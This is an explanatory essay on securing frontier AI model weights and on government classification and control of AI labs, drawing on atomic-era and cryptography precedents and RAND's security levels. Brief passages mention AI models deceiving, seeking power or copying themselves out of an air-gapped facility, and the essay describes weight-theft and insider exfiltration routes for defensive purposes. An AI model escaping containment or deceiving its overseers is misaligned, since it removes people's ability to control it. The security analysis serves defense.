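# Government classification and control of frontier AI labs: where supporters of weight security disagree

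## Protecting model weights and the forms that state control can take

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. These models can write software, find security flaws in computer networks and help plan military operations, so governments care who has them. In the United States, two groups have argued for protecting the models better against theft. China hawks judge AI policy mainly by its effect on rivalry with China. Safety advocates worry mainly about catastrophe from AI, whether through misuse, loss of human control or a seizure of power. The two groups disagree, with each other and among themselves, over whether the state should also put the labs under the kind of secrecy and command that governed the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs.

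### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training starts with mostly random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly as the model processes vast amounts of text and other data. The weights are stored in a very large file, and anyone who copies it can run the model.

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which is far greater than the cost of running it. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Those models are old now, but they illustrate the gap. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the calculations that use the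 weights. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

The lab also cannot supervise how a stolen copy is used. Ordinary customers send requests to the lab's servers, where the company can refuse requests, record them or close accounts. Labs also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can alter them to undo that training. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, relatively few training examples are enough to remove such safeguards while leaving the model's abilities intact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore compares stolen weights to open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download, except that a stolen model may come without any of the precautions that can accompany a deliberate release.

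Besides its weights, a lab can lose its engineers' know-how, the techniques that make training work better or cost less. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A rival can also obtain a model's abilities without taking its weights through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers.

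The difference affects how much state involvement people think necessary. Much of the work of guarding a file is technical. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts with giving employees access only while their jobs require it, then adds hardened systems and encrypted processing. Guarding know-how against the most capable spies means restricting people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list isolated facilities, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and doubt that a company could manage all of this without government help.

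### Why both groups want the weights protected

China hawks see the American lead in AI as a military and economic asset, and argue that theft would give it to the one rival able to use it fully. Feith's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, describes a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan in which China's army uses a stolen frontier model to find weak points in US military networks and knocks American forces in the Pacific offline. Lohn (2026), testifying to a congressional commission on China, adds that stolen technology would strengthen China's industry and undercut American markets and influence.

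Safety advocates fear that a stolen model would end up with people who face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that pushes labs toward caution. They also fear that theft would harm safety work at the leading labs. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that if a rival could catch up overnight, those labs would lose the lead that gives them time for safety and for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

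Hawks and safety advocates both talk about protecting a lead, but hawks want to keep and use it, while safety advocates want to be able to give some of it up by going slower when a model looks dangerous. Many people hold some of each view, and the difference hardly shows when the task is preventing theft. It starts to matter once somebody proposes putting the government in charge of the pace of development.

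### From advice to ownership

"Nationalization" is a poor word for most of what people propose. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides the question into custody of the models, authority to release them, control of access and the final right to decide, and puts the seizure of a company at the far end of a long scale. Six steps, ordered from weakest to strongest, cover most of that scale.

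The weakest form of state control is threat intelligence and advice. Agencies warn a lab about foreign groups trying to get in and share what they have learned from running their own secure sites. Labs cannot collect this themselves because they lack the classified intelligence that governments hold. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends sharing in both directions, though it accepts that agencies will withhold anything that could expose their sources. The government learns more about attacks on the lab but gains no power to give it orders. The lab reveals some of its weaknesses and can ignore the advice.

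Binding security standards give the government power over how a lab guards its weights, including who may access them, on which machines and in what kind of building. The lab can no longer decide how much to spend on security, though it still chooses what to build and whom to sell it to. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, makes the economic case for such standards. Mahmood argues that companies spend too little on preventing theft by foreign states because they bear only part of the harm it does to the country. He welcomes the security framework that Congress ordered in its defense authorization act for 2026 but finds it weak, because it sets no date for implementation and covers only direct military contractors.

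At the third step the lab becomes a cleared contractor, meaning that some of its staff and premises have passed government vetting to handle secret information. This extends the government's power to people, because an agency can keep a researcher off the work by withholding a security clearance. The lab can no longer choose freely whom to put in those jobs, which is a serious drawback in an industry that recruits worldwide. Mahmood cites an estimate that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American companies took their first degree in China. Labs have nonetheless asked for clearances. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how labs use their own models internally, records a request from Anthropic for faster ones. Not all hawks want clearances everywhere. In a scheme meant for technology startups in general, Feith would begin with voluntary help and add heavier duties only where a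 company takes classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access.

The fourth step, which clearances make possible, is classified work inside a private lab. OpenAI has proposed adapting models to classified data, such as geospatial intelligence, to make custom versions for national security. This work belongs in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building certified for handling classified intelligence. In the Cairo Review's version of this step, the government also directs part of a lab's capacity. The government gains power over information, including what a researcher may publish or tell a colleague who lacks clearance. The lab loses the right to discuss part of its own research, and independent researchers and the press lose the chance to check it.

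The fifth step, a centralized project, replaces competing frontier labs with a single national effort, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls The Project. The government gains power over who may train a frontier model and how fast. The labs stop being independent developers, even if their ownership doesn't change. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how that could happen. If a government monopolizes the computing power needed for frontier training, it has in practice banned everyone else from doing it, without buying any company. The structure of such a project remains open. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) allows for a public-private partnership, a new state lab or the takeover of existing ones, and raises the question of whether the result would be one giant program or several under common direction.

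The last form is government ownership, which lets the state appoint the board, collect the profits, sell the company or close it. Shareholders lose their property, and managers lose any independent basis for refusing the state's demands. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) rates this very unlikely in the United States because of the cost, the legal obstacles and the government's lack of practice at it in recent decades. It favors a partnership in which the companies still make money. The Cairo Review likewise expects something closer to the defense industry, with private owners, cleared staff, mandatory reporting and priority for the government in a crisis.

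The order is rough, because a government can own only part of a lab. In July 2026 Moon, in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating a 5% public stake in each leading AI company. A government with only a 5% stake would have less power over a lab than one that could enforce a security rule.

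### Classification, control, ownership and military use

People who talk about a Manhattan Project for AI usually treat four different things as one. Classification is a legal status under which only cleared people with a need to know may see the information, and disclosing it can be a crime. State control is the power to decide what a lab builds, who works there or who may use the model, regardless of who owns the company. Ownership concerns who holds legal title to the company. Military use concerns the purpose of the work. The Manhattan Project had all four, but each can occur alone.

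Safety testing already involves classification without other forms of state control. CSET reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national laboratories use classified datasets to test whether frontier models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The lab still owns the model, the testing does not transfer the decision to release it, and the purpose is to prevent such weapons. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 builds on this approach with voluntary classified testing before release.

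A government can exert some control over a lab without owning it. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. By its later account, the controls stayed in place until June 30. Officials decided who could use a private company's product without buying shares in the company, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they classified the models or demanded military work. The episode does not fit the six-step scale well, because the government used trade law to reach a strong form of control and skipped most of the steps below it.

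The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is an example of ownership without control. In 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9% of the company, 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. Owning the shares does not by itself make Intel's work secret or commit its chips to military use. Public ownership of an AI lab could also make its work more open. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the state should take over both companies if investors abandon them, and run them as public agencies whose models would be open, transparent and answerable to Congress. Their plan combines ownership with control but does not involve secrecy or weapons.

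Finally, AI can be put to military use without any government owning, directing or classifying the lab where the technology began. Mahmood claims that in April 2026 Iran attacked American forces with weapons systems running on Chinese AI made with stolen US technology. Mahmood advocates tougher policy toward China, and the claim concerns models derived from American work, which may not have involved stolen weights. If the claim is right, technology from American companies reached a battlefield because nobody guarded it well enough, with no state project involved. People who fear that government control would militarize AI also need to consider how weak security could do so.

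People who support protecting model weights from theft can still disagree about who should control them. Mahmood wants the government to set security standards for private labs. Feith wants it to give them classified intelligence and help vet their staff. Harjas thinks the country should not let labs push the frontier until they can withstand state hackers, which would limit the pace of development but leave open who would run the labs afterward. CSET supports help from the intelligence agencies, but also wants public disclosure, legal protection for whistleblowers and access for outside researchers, all of which classification could cut off.

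## 1939 to 2009: secrecy in atomic research and cryptography, and the law it left

People on both sides of the dispute over state control argue from two older cases, the atomic bomb and cryptography. The atomic case left the United States with a law under which a private person's ideas can be secret from the moment they exist. An intelligence agency sought a similar law for cryptography but failed to get it.

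### Szilard's voluntary secrecy

Physicists tried to keep atomic research secret before any official did. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others. When he heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms can split, he set out to keep further results from Germany. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the campaign from the participants' letters and interviews.

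Szilard proposed that laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark keep sending papers to journals, so that the submission date would prove who had found something first. The journals would delay printing, and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. He later suggested extra pay for young physicists, who would be giving up publications they needed for their careers.

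The plan nearly worked. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, disliked it but agreed to follow the majority. Two prominent British physicists backed it, and a rival group in Washington promised to hold back its results, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. The official American history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes this to one letter that an American journal received before everyone had joined the pact. Weart found that Joliot had other reasons: he believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, doubted that everyone else would keep quiet, and needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. In April 1939 *Nature* printed his team's estimate that each split atom releases three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. German scientists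 wrote to their government about it, and a British physicist warned his own government.

Secrecy took hold a year later, as France fell. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The government took no part. By then Szilard and his colleagues had held back some important results, including the Fermi group's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly, abandoned carbon, and depended on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

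So voluntary secrecy can work, but Szilard's plan needed every capable laboratory to take part, and it failed when one refused. Breit succeeded when most American physicists already felt that war was close. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

### Groves's compartments and the Soviet spies

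General Leslie Groves, who took command of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, relied on compartmentalization, under which each worker learned only what the job required. More than 100,000 people worked at the project's plants, and most did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Security officers vetted staff, opened mail and had some scientists followed.

This secrecy caused problems, including safety risks. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist on the project, later said that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, handled enriched uranium without knowing that storing too much of it together could start a chain reaction. The army let Feynman explain the danger only after Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, refused to take responsibility for the plant otherwise. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, won an exception to the rule so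 that its scientists could discuss the whole problem at a weekly meeting. He thought they would solve it faster that way.

At least two physicists at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, born in Germany, came with the British team in 1944. Theodore Hall, an American, was 18 when he arrived. Both had passed vetting, and neither knew about the other. In June 1945 Fuchs gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb, with a sketch and dimensions. Hall had already passed on an account of implosion, the method of squeezing the plutonium core with explosives, so Soviet scientists could check the two accounts against each other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design. Fuchs went to prison in Britain, but American prosecutors never charged Hall, partly because the evidence came from decoded Soviet telegrams that the government wanted to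 keep secret.

David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. It saved no more because, even with a design, the country still had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants.

A large state that steals model weights has much less left to do, because it already owns the computers to run them. Fuchs took something closer to a lab's know-how than to its weights, so his case is weak evidence about whether government security can protect a file. It is strong evidence that clearances and guarded sites do not reliably stop a committed insider, though nobody can say how many other spies Groves's methods kept out.

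### The fight over military control

In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. It would have put atomic research under a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, allowed serving officers to hold those posts, and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported it at first. Many younger scientists, who had worked under Groves's compartmentalization during the war, organized against it, and Szilard lobbied with them. They feared that the army would carry wartime secrecy into peacetime physics and that military control would make an arms race more likely. Their groups grew into the Federation of American Scientists.

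Senator Brien McMahon offered a rival bill that gave control to five full-time civilian commissioners. President Truman signed it in August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army.

The scientists got civilian control but much less openness than they wanted. While the Senate was considering the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic information. Senators turned a section on the dissemination of information into one on its control, and gave the military a formal liaison committee. The Act made the government the sole owner of the material for bombs. It stopped most cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the weapon, and allowed the death penalty for people who gave away secrets to harm the United States. Civilians then ran a system of secrecy much like the army's. A civilian agency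 in charge of frontier AI could be just as secretive, so people who worry about losing outside scrutiny would need to ask for more than civilian leadership.

### What a clearance can do to a dissenter

After the war Oppenheimer chaired the commission's main scientific advisory committee. In 1949 it advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, but Truman went ahead. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance after a former congressional aide told the FBI that he was probably a Soviet agent. The charges cited his resistance to the hydrogen bomb and his old ties to communists, which Groves had known about when he cleared Oppenheimer in 1943.

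At the hearing in April and May 1954, Oppenheimer had few of the protections a defendant has at trial. The commission's lawyer used classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyer, who had no clearance, could not read. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The three panel members found him loyal and careful with secrets but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission upheld the result four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Henry Smyth, the physicist who had written the official history of the bomb, dissented. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

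Oppenheimer had also given officials grounds for doubt by lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, as he later admitted. The commissioners who voted against him said they relied on his character and associations, not his advice on weapons. Officials can use clearances against dissenters partly because almost anyone's past contains something that could justify withdrawing one. A researcher fired by a company for objecting to its plans can usually take another job and explain the objection in public. If all the leading work is classified, losing a clearance shuts a researcher out of the whole field, and secrecy law limits what they can say about the reasons.

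### How private work becomes secret

Most government secrets begin when an authorized official classifies information, but atomic information can be secret without such a decision. The Code of Federal Regulations defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has released it. Because the definition applies no matter who produced the data, the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes such information as essentially "born classified": an academic with no federal money who works out a bomb design has created a secret, even if no official has seen it.

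The government has rarely used this power against private work. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that it knew of a single case, then corrected itself when current and former Energy Department officials remembered others. These were a laser method for separating uranium and some laser fusion technology that the company KMS Fusion developed in the early 1970s.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventors in any field, but only if they apply for a patent. The Patent Office shows defense agencies the applications that might be sensitive. If an agency head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, counted 6,149 orders in force at the end of 1958 and usually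 between 4,100 and 5,100 over the next twenty years. It found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors could ask for compensation, but had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945. Orders could also stay in force after the reason for them had gone. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in 1970, partly because destroying the secret scrap was so expensive, but the order on the patent application remained until 1975.

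In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, came close to testing the atomic law when it planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the account together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article was still Restricted Data, and a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against publication. Months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped its case before an appeals court could rule. The government had stopped a publisher for half a year, but the case left open whether the First Amendment allows Congress to make a private citizen's ideas secret from birth.

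Outside atomic energy, the rules on classification come mainly from presidential orders. President Carter's 1978 order barred officials from classifying the product of private research unless it drew on classified information that the developer had received, or the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, is broader. It allows an authorized official to classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced, or controls it. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do.

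### Weights that a company trains with its own money

If a lab trains a model on its own computers, with investors' money and no classified data, and the model is very good at breaking into computer networks, its weights would probably meet the conditions on subject and damage in Executive Order 13526. It would be harder to show that they meet the condition on ownership, because the government does not own them and neither produced nor ordered them.

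A lab can change that by its own choices. If it trains a model under a government contract, the weights are produced for the government. If it adapts a model to classified intelligence, as OpenAI has proposed, the adapted weights may contain secrets and therefore need protection. The original weights, which were not trained on the secret material, would still belong to the company, as would the weights of a model that officials test with classified data. A minority shareholding would not help the government much either, since a shareholder does not own a company's files.

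"Under the control" is the loosest part of the test. Officials might argue that weights come under government control once a binding rule governs who may access them. This reading would let the government classify a private model just by regulating it, which would leave little of the ownership condition. A lab would have good reason to challenge that reading in court.

The Atomic Energy Act could apply to private weights, but only because of their nuclear content. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that a model whose output explains how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the answer from public sources. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the Energy Department's nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for such leaks in April 2024, and Anthropic believed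 that no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before. A lab might avoid the problem by keeping weapons data out of training. The Act gives the government no power over a model that is dangerous only because it can write software to attack a power grid.

The Invention Secrecy Act does not apply to weights that a lab keeps as a trade secret and never describes in a patent application. Export controls, like those imposed on two Anthropic models in June 2026, do not make weights classified.

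So the government would probably need a new act of Congress to classify private weights reliably without buying or commissioning them. Such a law would face the constitutional question that the *Progressive* case left open, though the answer could be different for weights than for a magazine article. Nobody reads a file of weights as they would an article, so a court might treat it more like a machine than like speech. Researchers' papers and conversations about how to train a model would have a stronger claim to protection.

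### The NSA's campaign against open cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, ran into this gap in the law in the 1970s. Until then it had faced little competition from outside government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles behind modern cryptography, which let people communicate securely even if they have never met. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or learn from academic papers that their existing codes were weak.

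The NSA first tried to influence research funding. In April 1977, two of its officials told the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. The foundation's staff replied that they had already checked and that no such directive covered research. One of the officials remarked that they would have to get a law passed.

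That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, warning that it might be breaking arms export law. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own, but the letter frightened people at the time, as Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) recounts. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend Hellman, but added that the university could not go to jail for him. At a conference that October, two of Hellman's students stood silently on stage while he presented their work, because a professor could better withstand a prosecution. The government took no action.

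The agency also used patent law to obtain secrecy orders in 1978 against George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who had designed an encryption device, and against a group in Seattle with a cheap voice scrambler. The government withdrew both orders within months after public protest. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called Davida's order a bureaucratic error, but he had personally approved the scrambler order. His reviewers had disagreed about it, and he thought doubtful cases should be decided in favor of national security.

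Inman wanted authority like that in the Atomic Energy Act. According to Stanford Magazine, an internal NSA history describes his proposed bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration cared about academic freedom. The House committee found no legal basis for treating private ideas in cryptography as born classified, and warned that they might gain that status by regulation or agreement if Congress did nothing.

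### Voluntary review and its end

Inman settled for voluntary review. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of academics, with the NSA's general counsel as a member, to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed that researchers send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or delays, and authors could appeal to a panel or refuse. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would become a step toward a compulsory one.

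Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that about 46 papers had gone through the review system by then. The NSA objected to two and settled both cases with the authors, but still worried that a single paper with a radical breakthrough might slip through. Wallerstein also explains that the system was hard to copy because cryptography had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and a reviewing agency that understood the subject and rarely found a problem. Frontier AI research is far larger, and much of the most valuable work never becomes a paper.

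Accounts differ on how long the arrangement lasted. Stanford Magazine reports that it survived for a decade and, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to research. Banisar (1999), in *Stopping Science*, wrote that almost no cryptographers submitted papers any more unless they had a relationship with the agency. Most likely, the procedure formally remained in effect after most researchers had stopped using it.

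The NSA kept more influence where it did not need researchers' consent. It reviewed grant applications and pressed for a shorter key in the government's encryption standard, which made the code easier to break. Inman later had second thoughts. Foreign governments had adopted academic cryptography more slowly than he expected, so it did less damage than he had feared. Meanwhile, thieves had stolen parts of the F-35 fighter's design. Inman told Stanford Magazine that if he faced the choice again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make their systems available to protect corporate and government information.

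His change of mind matters for the protection of model weights because labs now rely on public cryptography to guard them. It shows that the NSA misjudged the balance between secrecy and openness when it looked mainly at how publication would harm its own spying. It does not prove that openness is always safe, and the agency returned to the subject in 2026 with a request to AI companies about their own cryptography research.

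### Whether the atomic bomb is a good guide

Aschenbrenner and others have taken the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Gibbons (2026) thinks that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons have paid too little attention to who commands the technology, what safety means, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning about power in a few hands. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier lab can release a model that might harm millions of people, though that harm would come later, through what users do with it. She cites two writers who observe that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to the public release of a general-purpose technology that people can keep improving.

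That difference weakens the case for copying Groves's methods. Hardly anyone outside the government needed an atomic bomb, so secrecy denied the public little it would have used. Frontier models, however, are used by companies, hospitals and software developers. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) contrast the Manhattan Project, a secret military program with one purpose, with AI, which has uses across the economy. They expect that the public would not trust AI if its development were secret and centralized. They would rather follow the Apollo program, which had civilian leadership and operated in public view. They object to the form of a Manhattan Project for AI, but still want strong protection for models against theft.

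Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, distrusts historical comparisons more generally. He argues that people know how past events ended and usually pick ones that ended tolerably, so the comparison reassures them without giving them a reason to feel safe.

The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* replies that people with nuclear experience should adapt their tools rather than stay out of the debate. It accepts that states do not control AI as they control nuclear weapons, that nobody can yet reliably verify what others are doing with it, and that it is harder to contain. The reply is strongest when applied to institutions. Officials can misuse clearances and vetted scientists can spy whether or not a model resembles a bomb, and the Atomic Energy Act remains the obvious text to copy if Congress ever wants to classify private AI research.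 Cryptography is probably the better precedent for how such a law would affect everyone else, because there too the public needed the technology that the government wanted to restrict.

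## 2023 to May 2024: early safety proposals and what labs cannot secure alone

Safety advocates began asking for guarded, government-run AI research in April 2023, before China hawks took up the idea and more than a year before Aschenbrenner described The Project. Most of them worried more about an AI escaping human control, or about companies racing to build one, than about foreign spies.

### Hogarth's island, Hammond's Manhattan Project and MAGIC

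Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who owned a small stake in Anthropic, set out the earliest of these plans in the *Financial Times*. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), he imagined an island where experts would try to build superhuman AI in an air-gapped facility, one with no link to outside computer networks. Governments would outlaw all other attempts, and a system could leave the island for commercial use only once it was provably safe. Hogarth wanted an intergovernmental body like CERN, the particle physics laboratory, to run the research so that profit would no longer drive it. He compared the work to making viruses more dangerous in order to study them, which governments regulate more strictly than developing new medicines.

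Hogarth called the island a thought experiment, and he did not expect China to undermine it. He thought the Communist Party would stop any company from building something more powerful than Xi Jinping, and that American chip sanctions would hold Chinese labs back anyway. *After Mythos* (Rosen and Covino, 2026) puts China roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier, a gap that leaves less time for slow and careful research than Hogarth assumed.

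Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, followed in May with an essay in Politico, *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). A week later he gave the details in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would own air-gapped data centers, and the Energy Department or another civilian agency would oversee them. Labs could continue low-risk work as before. To train a model somewhat stronger than GPT-4, a lab would have to disclose its plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the weights closed. Labs could do the riskiest training only in the government's data centers, under official supervision.

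Hammond wanted the government to fund AI research rather than slow it down. It would pay for models far more powerful than companies could justify commercially, including some it suspected were dangerous, so that researchers could look for deception and power-seeking years before such models reached the market. The original Manhattan Project cost about $24 billion in 2023 dollars, and he thought several billion would be enough for his. He admitted that the project might produce a superintelligence by accident, but preferred to find out under controlled conditions. People who think that training such a model is itself dangerous would reject this plan. An air gap stops a model from copying itself onto the internet, but it doesn't control what staff do with the model's answers.

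In October 2023, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the most restrictive plan, a treaty organization that would be the world's only lawful developer of advanced AI. Member states would order cloud companies to block any outside training run above a compute limit, for which the paper suggested 10^24 arithmetic operations. They would also deny advanced chips to countries that refused to join. The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

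MAGIC's staff would work in compartments behind biometric locks, and the consortium would monitor their private lives. Anyone who leaked could go to prison, and former staff could not take similar AI jobs elsewhere. One reason for these rules, largely separate from theft by a rival state, was that Hausenloy and colleagues feared safety research could itself be dangerous. A method for getting the same ability out of a smaller, better-understood model might also make the largest models much stronger. The consortium would therefore vet findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member countries. *Taking control* (2023) repeated the plan that month, adding security clearances and a promise that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of AI. It is hard to see how the public would exercise that oversight without access to the site or its research.

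Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrets can be kept, but it failed to keep out the spies Fuchs and Hall. A consortium that hired from many countries would probably find it even harder to keep spies out. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that broad membership conflicts with security, and suggest letting many countries join the moratorium but few take part in the most advanced work. They also concede that central control might slow safety research by reducing the variety of approaches, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

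### How RAND built its security levels

All three plans depended on a facility that could contain its models and keep intruders out. In May 2024 RAND published the first detailed account of what that would take. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including six government security specialists, 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and two experts on disloyal employees. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories ranging from cracked passwords and tampered software updates to bribery, burglary and military takeover. RAND included a method if there was evidence of its successful use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to appear soon, or if several of them vouched for attacks that had never become public.

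The experts then scored how likely each of five classes of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. RAND assigned each defense to the lowest of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, at which the attackers could carry out the attack it was meant to stop. A lab at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professional hackers making only a moderate effort. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority. Eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond all attackers except the state groups, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never consider them.

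The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed less as the levels rose. At the top level, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND itself concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, and that implementing all its measures would probably require help from the national security community.

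### A recruited employee at each level

A foreign intelligence service could recruit a researcher at a frontier lab to copy a model's weights without revealing that a government is involved. RAND points out that a spy can pose as whoever the target would like to help. If the researcher already thinks the labs are moving too fast, for example, the spy can pose as a campaigner for slower AI development.

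At SL2, nothing reliably stops a researcher from stealing the weights. The lab encrypts them, keeps them on servers, requires a hardware key at login and records every access, but the researcher is a legitimate user and passes every check. The records may identify the thief after the weights have been taken. RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders and calls them one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level.

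SL3 is the first level that accounts for employees recruited by an attacker. Most researchers can no longer read the weights directly and instead use software that runs the model and returns limited results. RAND suggests that at most 50 people handle the weights directly, on an isolated network, and that at most 20 be able to copy them.

At SL4 the main obstacle is physical. The lab installs connections that can carry very little data out of the protected area, and RAND suggests limiting total outgoing traffic to about 5% of the size of the weights per year. Our researcher would need 20 years to send out the whole file. But RAND also advises labs to assume that a useful copy might be a tenth of the full size or smaller, and a tenth would get out in two years if nobody noticed. RAND wants more research before anyone settles on a figure. Smuggling out a drive would also be difficult. Guards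 keep phones and storage devices away from the machines, and even two people together cannot enter without further approval. The lab would also vet those with direct access roughly as the US military vets people who handle nuclear weapons.

Under RAND's SL5, researchers never work on the system alone. Armed guards protect the site, several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and a storage device that leaves can hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. RAND would still allow 50 gigabytes out each month, enough to move a one-terabyte model in 20 months, so this defense depends heavily on the people who review what leaves. A tamperproof device that held the weights and ran the model but could not release the weights would be a stronger defense, but RAND knew of none in 2024.

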